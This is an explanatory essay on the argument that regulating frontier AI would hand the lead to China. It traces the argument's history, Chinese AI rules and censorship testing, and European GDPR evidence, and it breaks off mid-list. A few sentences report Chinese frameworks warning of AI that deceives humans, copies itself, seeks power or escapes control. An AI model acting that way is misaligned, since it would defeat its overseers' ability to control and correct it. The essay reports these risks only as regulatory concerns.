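# Would regulating frontier AI hand the lead to China and make the global internet more authoritarian?

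## The argument, step by step, and where it came from

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Most are large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Today's chatbots and agents are built on them. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models, followed by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Since 2023, Congress and several states have debated whether to require American developers to test their models, obtain licences or slow down.

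Nearly every debate about regulating AI includes the objection that rules would hold back American companies while China carried on. Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead, or will it save us*, surveyed the debate before the midterm elections and listed this as the main argument against regulation. President Donald Trump had just warned of "a very bad position" if the country failed to "win AI". Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said, "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots."

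In a longer version of the objection, the country with the best AI will also shape what the world's software lets people read and say online, so if that country is China, people everywhere will live with more censorship and surveillance.

### The five steps

Written out, the longer version runs as follows:

1. Regulation slows American frontier AI.
2. It slows American frontier AI by more than the American lead.
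3. China then leads.
4. The leader sets standards and norms for other countries.
5. Chinese leadership would make the global internet more authoritarian.

The conclusion about the internet depends on all five steps. Someone can accept that China would take the lead without accepting that censorship would increase in Brazil or Kenya. The argument can also be weak even when each step is plausible. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all five is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). Defenders can fairly reply that a one-in-three chance of a bad and lasting outcome is enough to worry about.

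Whether regulation slows companies down depends on the rule. A law can delay a release, take up engineers' time or frighten off investors, but it can also lead to useful inventions. *Regulate or Compete?*, from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, gives the example of credit cards. In 1974 Congress limited what cardholders owed for fraud, so the payment networks had to bear the losses. They responded with one of the first commercial uses of neural networks, to spot unusual spending. Many AI proposals apply only above a certain amount of compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. Lawmakers often measure it in operations, and 10^26 is a common legal threshold. Such a threshold exempts small firms and covers the leaders, which are the companies this argument is about.

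How much regulation would shrink the American lead depends on whether it causes a single delay or a lasting slowdown. The lead is the number of months the best Chinese models take to match the best American ones. Suppose it is six months. A law that delayed American companies once, by two months, would leave them four months ahead. But if rules made American progress permanently 10% slower than Chinese progress, the lead would shrink by a tenth of a month every month and run out after five years. So an opponent of regulation can accept that no single law causes much delay and still worry about the combined effect of many.

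This calculation assumes that Chinese companies move at the same speed whatever the Americans do, which may be wrong. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, cheaply passes on some of the stronger model's abilities. Chinese developers can also study American open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Insofar as Chinese companies catch up by copying, slowing the American companies would slow them too. Export controls, which here means mainly government limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad, help preserve the lead by slowing China. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A government that tried it would be choosing how much of the lead to give up.

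"China then leads" assumes that the regulation would cause China's lead, rather than something that would have happened anyway. It also matters what China would lead in. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the race would depend mainly on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. By that measure, a country could have the better models and still lose if the rest of the world adopted its rival's technology more widely.

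Smith's remark also describes one way a leader might set norms for others. People who adopt a product also get its defaults, including which topics it won't discuss. The other way is through formal rules. Engineers and officials negotiate technical standards, which are agreed specifications for making different companies' products work together or for testing them. Internet governance is the wider set of bodies, treaties and rules that determine how the internet is run and what states may do to it. A lead in AI models doesn't give a government extra votes in a treaty negotiation, so it affects the first route much more directly than the second.

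The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) described what a Chinese lead in AI would bring in its post *Ben Horowitz* (2026). The post called the weights of Chinese models "encoded values" that will shape how billions of devices treat subjects from Tiananmen Square to free speech. This claim is about open-weight models people already use, so it could be true even if China is not ahead at the frontier.

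Many people who raise China in this debate aren't particularly concerned about the internet. They fear a stronger Chinese military or a weaker American economy, so their argument can end at the step where China takes the lead. Doubts about standards and censorship don't affect this shorter argument.

### From Facebook to frontier AI

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Its opening lines refer to building a "first-mover advantage", and it aimed to make China a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation of the industry's lobbying, identifies the plan as the source of American fears of losing such a race.

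Technology companies soon began raising this fear when they faced regulation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, appeared before the Senate because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked what legislation might help. According to the official US Congress record, Zuckerberg accepted clearer disclosure, user control and special consent for face recognition, but insisted that American companies must stay free to innovate in such areas "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* pointed out that China already had three billion-dollar face recognition companies and the United States had none, largely because the Chinese government backed the technology and used it for public surveillance. Face recognition was therefore a poor example,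 since looser American privacy law would not have given companies a government customer like that. Press photographs of Zuckerberg's notes also showed a prepared answer on antitrust that read "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

Zuckerberg added the part about values in a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019. According to Facebook's *Mark Zuckerberg Stands for Voice and Free Expression* (2019), American platforms "with strong free expression values" had until recently defined the internet in almost every country outside China. Zuckerberg said that almost all the major platforms had been American a decade earlier, but six of the top ten were now Chinese. He also said that TikTok censored mentions of protests, even in the United States, and that if another nation's platforms set the rules, a different set of values would define public discussion. His speech contains nearly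 all of the second half of the five-step argument, applied to social networks instead of AI models.

The count of six in ten was weaker evidence than it seemed, because a platform can rank among the world's largest on Chinese users alone and set no rules for anybody else. Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Warns China's Censored Internet Could Still Win Out* noted that most of China's big platforms do not catch on abroad, with TikTok the exception. Zuckerberg was also an awkward person to make the argument, since he had spent years trying to bring Facebook into China. He told the Georgetown audience that "they never let us in". At a later Senate hearing on those efforts, Senator Josh Hawley accused him of having developed censorship tools for the Chinese Communist Party, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Zuckerberg wants to eat his free-speech cake and have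 it too* (2019), Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, dismissed the speech as "23 minutes of contradictions". Still, TikTok did show that a Chinese product could win a large foreign audience, and it was reasonable to worry about what would come with it.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence shifted the argument from platforms to national power. Congress had set up the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired it. In 2021 it warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, it recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Schmidt added his own argument against regulating early. In an interview that Navigating AI Risks quotes, he proposed waiting "until something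 bad happens" before regulating, since China was not "busy stopping things because of regulation".

The argument took a milder form when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he proposed a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale, with safety tests before release and independent audits. He said a compute threshold would be the easiest way to decide which work needed a license, but a list of dangerous capabilities would be more accurate. Asked about the perils of such an agency, he said it could slow American industry so much that China or somebody else progressed faster. Altman wanted regulation, and raised competition with China as a limit on how to do it. At the same hearing, Senator Chris Coons added the point about values, saying that China insisted that its AI reinforce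 the core values of the Communist Party.

Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the version of the argument that opponents of regulation still quote. According to the summary in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Andreessen argued that China sees AI as a means of authoritarian population control and intends to spread that vision across the world, so "the single greatest risk of AI" is Chinese dominance. The essay said China would do this through 5G networks, loans under the Belt and Road programme of overseas construction, and consumer apps such as TikTok. These are all ways of getting technology into other countries, and none of them depends on having the best language model. Fortune (2023) reported that the essay ended with a call for "absolute global dominance" by American and Western AI and the words "We win, they lose". In an essay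 that same year, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding disputed that China was close to winning.

By 2025 the argument was government policy. Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He also accused hostile foreign adversaries of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to Grabien's transcript, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. In May Altman returned to the Senate. Asked how far ahead of China the United States was, he answered "not a huge amount of time", according to Fortune (2025), and asked for regulation that "does not slow us down". He questioned the need even for AI standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no licensing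 power, saying "I don't think we need it", though he allowed that they could be helpful. A shorter lead would be a respectable reason for his change of tone. Another may be that OpenAI had grown into a very large business in the meantime.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published that summer, opened with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant there said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States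 set the global standard". Bessent's "standard" could mean a technical specification, a legal rule or the product most people use. Arguments that the country leading in AI will set norms for others tend to rely on this ambiguity, because evidence for one meaning can pass as evidence for the others.

### Who makes the argument, and what they gain

Companies have made the same argument against very different rules, so the fact that they make it is little evidence of how much harm any particular rule would do. Facebook cited China in opposing both privacy law and a breakup of the company. Bloomberg reported that on the day of the Georgetown speech, the executive in charge of Facebook's planned digital currency said China would take advantage if regulators blocked the project. In 2021 a trade association whose members included Google, Amazon and Apple warned that antitrust bills would undermine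 American technology leadership.

Transformer describes the AI industry's financial interest in the argument. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to back friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta finances the American Edge Project, which advertises on the same theme. OpenAI's submission to the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, and its proposals for beating China included looser copyright rules on training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Sacks said of Washington. Palantir and Scale AI, both military suppliers, pressed for more Pentagon spending on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

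Transformer has interests of its own, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's export controls, and has close links with Anthropic. The investigation therefore comes from one side of this dispute, though that doesn't change the facts about spending and contracts. Transformer also argues more broadly that China is not racing towards human-level AI in the way Silicon Valley imagines, and that Beijing cares more about using AI across the economy. Even if that is true, it only partly answers the five-step argument, because a country can take the lead without aiming to, and using AI across the economy is close to what Brad Smith called winning.

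People use the same fear to argue for incompatible policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the United States if it builds powerful AI first, and concludes that Washington should tighten controls on chips. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" and calls the controls misguided. Both accept that China must not lead, and each conclusion suits the company behind it. Somebody who shares their premise still has to show that a given safety rule would shrink America's lead more than, for example, selling China better chips would.

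A version of the argument deserves a serious answer, even when self-interest motivates the people making it. In that version, America's lead is short, so the country has few months to lose to mistakes. American law binds American companies, which are ahead, but not their Chinese rivals. Once schools, offices and ministries have built their systems around one country's models, switching to another's is expensive, so even a brief Chinese lead at the wrong moment could have lasting effects. The Chinese models would come from companies that answer to a government which censors at home. A defender would add that Congress can pass a law later if the industry moves too fast, but cannot restore a lost lead by legislation. Advocates of regulation object most to that last point, because some of the accidents they fear could not be undone either.

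### Which rules depend on China

In much of the debate, people treat "regulation" as one thing. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, distinguished between kinds of regulation in September 2026. His paper, *AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein 2026), examines the claim that the United States should not regulate AI unless China does too.

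Sunstein begins with air pollution. He observes that nobody says Americans should be unable to sue a neighbouring power plant, or that the Clean Air Act should lapse, until China acts too, because the smoke harms people at home and the rule protects them. The same reasoning applies when AI companies face liability for libel or fraud, or prosecution for antitrust violations. Sunstein then imagines an AI regulatory commission that goes somewhat beyond existing law, for instance to protect property rights and cybersecurity. He argues that the commission might be a good or a bad idea, but if it is bad, the reason is "not (mostly)" that China has failed to act.

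Sunstein finds two fears behind the demand to wait for China: that the United States would fall behind, and that its rules would achieve nothing because Chinese systems would cause the same harms anyway. Neither is a strong objection to a rule on fraud, which protects American victims whatever happens in China. They are stronger objections to a rule that changes what American developers can build. Sunstein's example is a rule that is meant to stop AI from launching cyberattacks but also stifles AI for defending against them, which "might be very bad". Sunstein therefore says the commission should protect against serious domestic risks without blocking desirable innovation or endangering American interests. Sunstein also thinks an agreement with China is very important, but denies that acting without one is a mistake.

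The essay mostly leaves the harder category, rules that slow capabilities as such, implicit. A reader, Matt Reardon, addressed it directly in a comment, writing that the current fight is less about whether any sensible AI rules exist than about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks, and that such rules reach into the "winner take all conduct at the heart of AI development". Reardon has a point about the politics, since few of the people who warn about China object to rules against fraud.

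Applied to the five steps, the distinction removes many laws from the dispute. A ban on using AI to swindle pensioners would not obviously delay American laboratories by six months, so the argument fails against it at the start. Pacing is at the other extreme, because its purpose is to slow capabilities and the size of the lead determines how far it can go. Most actual proposals fall in between. The licensing agency that Altman described in 2023 would test models before release, which would protect Americans from dangerous models but also hold some models back. Whether the argument about China applies to it depends on whether the tests take weeks or most of a year.

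## China's own AI rules and the rise of its AI companies

Chinese law already requires companies to test AI models before releasing them to the public, and the process typically takes months. China is therefore an obvious test of the argument's first step, that regulation slows frontier AI. Chinese companies were well behind American ones when the main rules were introduced in 2023, and they have since closed most of the gap.

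### How the rules grew

The government started with recommendation algorithms, which rank feeds, videos and search results. Its rules for them took effect in March 2022. According to the Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, the rules require services to follow "mainstream values" and "actively transmit positive energy", a favourite phrase of President Xi Jinping's and a euphemism for censorship. They also forbid companies from using algorithms to register fake accounts or push harmful material to children.

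Rules on synthetic media, including deepfakes, followed in January 2023. Services must label synthetic content and prompt users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit. Services must also rebut "rumours" and report them to the authorities, which helps the Communist Party suppress accounts of events that differ from its own. The Asia Society does not consider curbing deepfakes inherently authoritarian, and suggests democracies could try out parts of the Chinese rules.

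After ChatGPT appeared, the Chinese government wrote measures on generative AI, which took effect in mid-2023. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, considers them by far the most important of China's AI rules. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), he says their main aim is to keep publicly used models from producing content that violates China's information controls.

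China's rules have since expanded to more subjects. A compulsory standard for labelling AI-generated content, covering visible labels and hidden metadata, has applied since September 2025, according to a Tech Jacks Solutions compliance guide. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, intended partly to support AI and widen enforcement, took effect in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*.

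In April 2026 regulators finished their rules on AI companions, which came into force in July. The rules ban virtual partners and family members for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. For adults the final text was milder than the draft, as the comparison in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) shows. The draft would have covered all "human-like" AI and required companies to have a human take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final rules cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and call for companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

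Also in April, ten government bodies told universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

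China still has no general AI law like the European Union's. Three groups of legal scholars have proposed one, and in August a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. But Concordia AI found two state media articles from that April arguing against a general law, one of them on the ground that conditions were "not ripe". The worry, which many people in Washington would share, was that a single law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

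### What a company must do before release

According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to file its algorithm with the national internet regulator and its generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office. An app that only calls on someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local registration.

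TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, sets the details of the tests. It published a technical document in February 2024 to support the measures on generative AI. That document had a draft successor, which a fuller national standard replaced in November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the technical document and the standard.

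According to the 2025 standard, as translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), vetting begins before a company collects any data. The company samples each proposed source, such as a website or a public dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection, and then filters everything before training. The finished service faces these checks:

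| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
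| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight fall under "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, such as by sex, age or region. The rest include copyright infringement, defamation, breaches of privacy, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. When Sheehan writes that models must answer at least 90% of sensitive questions "correctly", he is describing answers that avoid these risks, so an evasive or one-sided answer might qualify. A model can also give unacceptable answers to 100 questions in 1,000 and still pass.

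The limit on refusals makes the test harder, because a company cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse every political question. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, occupation and health, so the company has to train the model to discuss these subjects acceptably.

Under the 2024 document, a company could run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm, and at least three responsible managers had to sign the report (CSET, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). The standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and new test questions every month. After release, companies also need staff to monitor the service and must suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden material.

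It is uncertain how strictly regulators apply these requirements. The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, but one of the purposes listed in its introduction is to support filing and testing, so a company that ignores it takes a risk. CSET doubts that the more stringent parts are enforceable, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and how quickly they release new models. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) also found that the committee often took months to release the full text of standards, which probably made it harder for companies to comply.

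The system also doesn't cover companies' internal use of AI, research that they don't offer to the public or their operations overseas, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. A Chinese company can train a very powerful model, use it to write the company's code and sell access to it abroad without waiting for the domestic filing.

### Delays, departures and registrations

The rules slowed companies down at first. Sheehan reports that some waited several months to learn whether regulators would approve their models. Others looked at the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial applications. This is evidence for the first step of the argument, and people who cite China as proof that regulation is harmless tend to leave it out.

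Registration still typically takes two to five months from filing, according to ChinaTalk, though cases vary widely. If an American licensing agency took as long, the delay could use up much of a six-month lead, at least in what the public can use.

But a company's engineers can train the next model while officials examine the last one, so a three-month wait for every model makes each release three months late without slowing the rate of progress. The wait still does some lasting harm, because a company that launches late earns less and learns less from its users, and one that leaves the field may never return.

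The number of registered services has grown quickly. Cui (2025), in the state-owned China Daily, gave totals of 64 in December 2023, 302 a year later and more than 490 by July 2025. By the end of 2025 there were 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). There were 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 apps that use a registered model, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Regulators accepted 133 new services in September and October 2026, more than twice as many as they had accepted by the end of 2023.

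So the filing system has not stopped the flow of new products. The figures show little more than that, because they count services rather than frontier models and leave out the companies that gave up in 2023. They also don't measure quality, and a registered service may be years behind the best.

### Sheehan's case that China caught up while regulating

In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have set up voluntary government testing of powerful new models 90 days before release. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. About two weeks later he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

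Sheehan responded that China has had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. When the generative AI measures took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind and the gap looked likely to widen. Instead, Chinese companies began producing models that could compete with American ones on capability and beat them on efficiency. In early 2025, DeepSeek's success cut the value of American technology companies by hundreds of billions of dollars. Sheehan adds that neither version of Trump's order came close to what China requires of its developers.

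He does not credit regulation with any of this, because he thinks policy matters far less than talent, capital and compute. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies as large as Alibaba have the engineers and money to build at scale. American companies have since regained some of their advantage for the same reason, since they have far more capital and compute, whatever rules either government adopts.

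Sheehan's other explanation is the way China regulates. Officials describe their approach as *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". They issue narrow rules on particular problems, reuse tools from earlier ones and leave many details to technical standards, which companies help to write. Regulators had only a crude understanding of the technology when they began meeting companies about algorithms in 2022, but years of designing tests and reviewing results made enforcement "far more streamlined and reasonable". The changes to the companion rules fit this account, because officials dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet while tightening protections for children.

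American regulators would find this hard to copy. Sheehan concedes that they have few chances to gain the same experience, though he points to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose technical staff have tested models with OpenAI and Anthropic. An American company can also fight a rule in court for years, and Congress rarely revises technical laws as often as every few months. China's rules may have been bearable partly because of a form of government in which officials can change them quickly and companies have little power to resist.

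### What the rules may have cost

China's rise is strong evidence that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, but much weaker evidence that regulation does not slow progress. Suppose Chinese models would have improved 30% faster than American ones without rules, but improved only 20% faster with them. China would still have caught up, and the shrinking gap alone would not have shown that the rules had slowed it down. If Sheehan is right that talent and money matter much more than policy, the success of Chinese companies is also weak evidence about whether policy helped or hurt them.

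China was also catching up, so its companies could copy from the leaders, by distillation and other means. This may have partly hidden how much the rules held them back. American companies at the frontier have no one ahead of them to copy, so they would have fewer ways to make up for a delay.

Some rules may even have helped Chinese companies. The 2024 document required anyone building a public service on another company's foundation model to use one that its maker had filed with the regulator. This excluded foreign models that had not been filed and left more of a huge market to domestic developers. The government was also promoting the industry, as it had since its 2017 plan. An American safety law would not protect American companies this way in their home market, where the leading companies already compete mainly with each other.

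A fair test would compare China as it is with China without the rules, which nobody can observe. Researchers could still improve on a simple before-and-after comparison. Because the filing system doesn't cover overseas operations, they could compare when the same model became available abroad and in China. They could also trace the companies that abandoned generative AI in 2023 and find out what they had been building. They would have to separate the effects of the rules from those of other changes in those years, including the rush of investment after ChatGPT and American export controls on chips.

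Censorship might weaken the models as well as delay them. When a developer rejects a source because 6% of it is unacceptable, it also loses the 94% that is acceptable. The 2024 document also barred developers from training on information that China blocks. The people who write test questions and retrain models to answer them could be doing other work. The models are clearly worse on the censored subjects, because the rules are meant to make them give a restricted account of Chinese politics and history.

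It is harder to tell whether a model also becomes worse at mathematics or programming. Most mathematics and computer code has nothing to do with the 31 risks, so the filters would not remove it. The performance of China's best models also makes a severe effect unlikely, though a modest one could easily be obscured by other differences between Chinese and American companies. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the required filters and political retraining, then compare the results on subjects far from politics.

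China's experience is hard to apply to the American debate mainly because its rules mostly concern what models output. None of the 31 risks covers a model's ability to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to such dangers, and to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, but it set no test for them. In Sunstein's terms, the rules mainly address domestic harm, as the Party defines it, and they leave developers free to make models as capable as they can. An American agency that held back a model because it was too good at hacking would be restricting capability directly. China's experience offers little guidance on the drawbacks of doing that, and still less on the drawbacks of pacing.

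Chinese officials have begun to discuss these dangers more seriously. A safety framework issued under the internet regulator in September 2024 warned that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and seek power, and the next year's edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding but could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said the government had raised the subject but hadn't "made up their mind".

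The 2026 rules on ethics review and agents come closer to the kind of regulation that Americans are arguing about. Ethics committees can examine a project before work begins, and the guidelines on agents cover the actions AI systems take as well as the content they produce. But both date only from the spring of 2026, long after Chinese companies had done most of their catching up. If regulators enforce the rules strictly and the companies keep up their pace, Sheehan's argument will be considerably stronger.

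## Europe's data protection and AI laws: what regulation cost

Opponents of AI regulation usually use Europe, not China, as their example. The European Union (EU) regulates technology companies more strictly than the United States does, and it has no equivalent of Google, Amazon or OpenAI. In his Paris speech in February 2025, Vance told Europeans that they were "late to the race" in AI because of their regulations, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

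This warning combines the claim that European laws were costly with the claim that those costs explain why Europe has so few leading technology companies. Economists have tested the first claim in some detail for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The second is much harder to test.

The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to process personal data, and people can demand to see, correct or delete what a company holds about them. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. The law covers any company that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based. This makes its effects hard to study, because there are few companies outside its scope to use as a comparison.

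### A third of the apps

The most dramatic findings come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the store had shrunk by almost a third. Launches of new apps fell by 47%.

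The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of total usage. The apps that were never launched may have mattered more. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages half of all launches may also prevent nearly half of the hits. Launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Using a model of how people choose between apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

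Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared. For developers in six other countries, including India and Japan, the figure ranged from 38% to 50%. The researchers concluded that the GDPR had affected developers almost everywhere, but something else that affected the whole store could have produced the same numbers. Their case therefore depends on when apps disappeared and which ones did. Of the apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's contacts, 30% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16% of the others. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs.

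Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, attributed the drop in apps on Google's store to Google's own removals. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps that developers had not updated for newer versions of Android, the first removal on that scale in the store's ten years. It was also removing apps that collected sensitive information without a privacy policy, which could explain why apps with sensitive permissions left faster. On one day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect, the store lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no similar drop.

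This is a strong objection to the figures on exits, but it doesn't explain the fall in launches. Launches also halved on Apple's store, where Google's clear-out cannot have been the cause. But they had started falling on both stores before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the GDPR, or the market may have been filling up. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no unaffected apps for comparison.

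### Investment, profits and the price of data

Studies of investment have a better comparison group. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals, in which investors buy stakes in young companies, in the EU and elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. If European and American deals would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened after May 2018 is the effect of the law. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to those in the United States, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), a summary from the journal's publisher. The drop was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

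A privacy law should hurt data-heavy companies most, so this pattern points to the GDPR more than to a general European slump. Comparing the EU with the rest of the world gave similar results, which makes an American event, such as the tax cut at the start of 2018, a less likely cause.

The 26% may still overstate what Europe lost, because some of the money may have moved to the countries used for comparison. If Europe and America each start with 100 deals a month and investors move ten from Europe to America, Europe loses 10% of its deals but falls 18% relative to America. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and moved towards ventures closer to home. The original study also covers less than a year of enforcement, and the effect was largest in the first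 six months, when investors could not yet know how strict regulators would be.

Losses look smaller for established companies. *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) examined about 277,000 companies with patents in 31 countries between 2011 and 2020. Because the law also covers foreign companies that sell to Europeans, the study left out European companies and compared foreign industries that sold a lot to European consumers with those that sold little. After the law took effect, technology companies with high exposure to Europe made 2.1% less profit. Their sales did not change, which suggests that profits fell because of compliance costs rather than lost customers.

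Frey and Presidente ran the same test on mining and manufacturing companies, which handle less personal data, and found no effect. From 2019 onward, they could no longer detect a loss of profit among technology companies, though they had much less data for those years. Smaller companies seemed to suffer more. They do not call the result causal, because companies that sell to Europe may differ from others in ways they could not measure. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated average losses of 8.1% of profits and 2.2% of sales, according to Tech Monitor. People who still quote those figures make the law look several times more expensive than the published study does.

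*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how a law can greatly change companies' behaviour but barely raise their costs. The paper uses seven years of records from a global cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones, as if the price of data had risen by 22%. But their total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most companies spend little on data compared with computing.

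The better-designed studies find real costs, which fell hardest on companies that were young, small or dependent on data. None of them estimates the value of the privacy people gained.

### The AI Act and its moving deadlines

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, is much closer than the GDPR to what Americans are debating. Makers of general-purpose models, which include large language models, must document how they built each model and give information to companies that build products on it. They must also have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

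The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and gives its maker further duties. The company must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not need a regulator's permission to release the model, so in this respect the Act is lighter than China's law.

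A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how companies can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral signed within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act.

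In 2026 the EU postponed large parts of the Act through an amending law called the digital omnibus. Parliament approved it on 16 June, and national governments gave their final approval in the Council later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The main dates are now:

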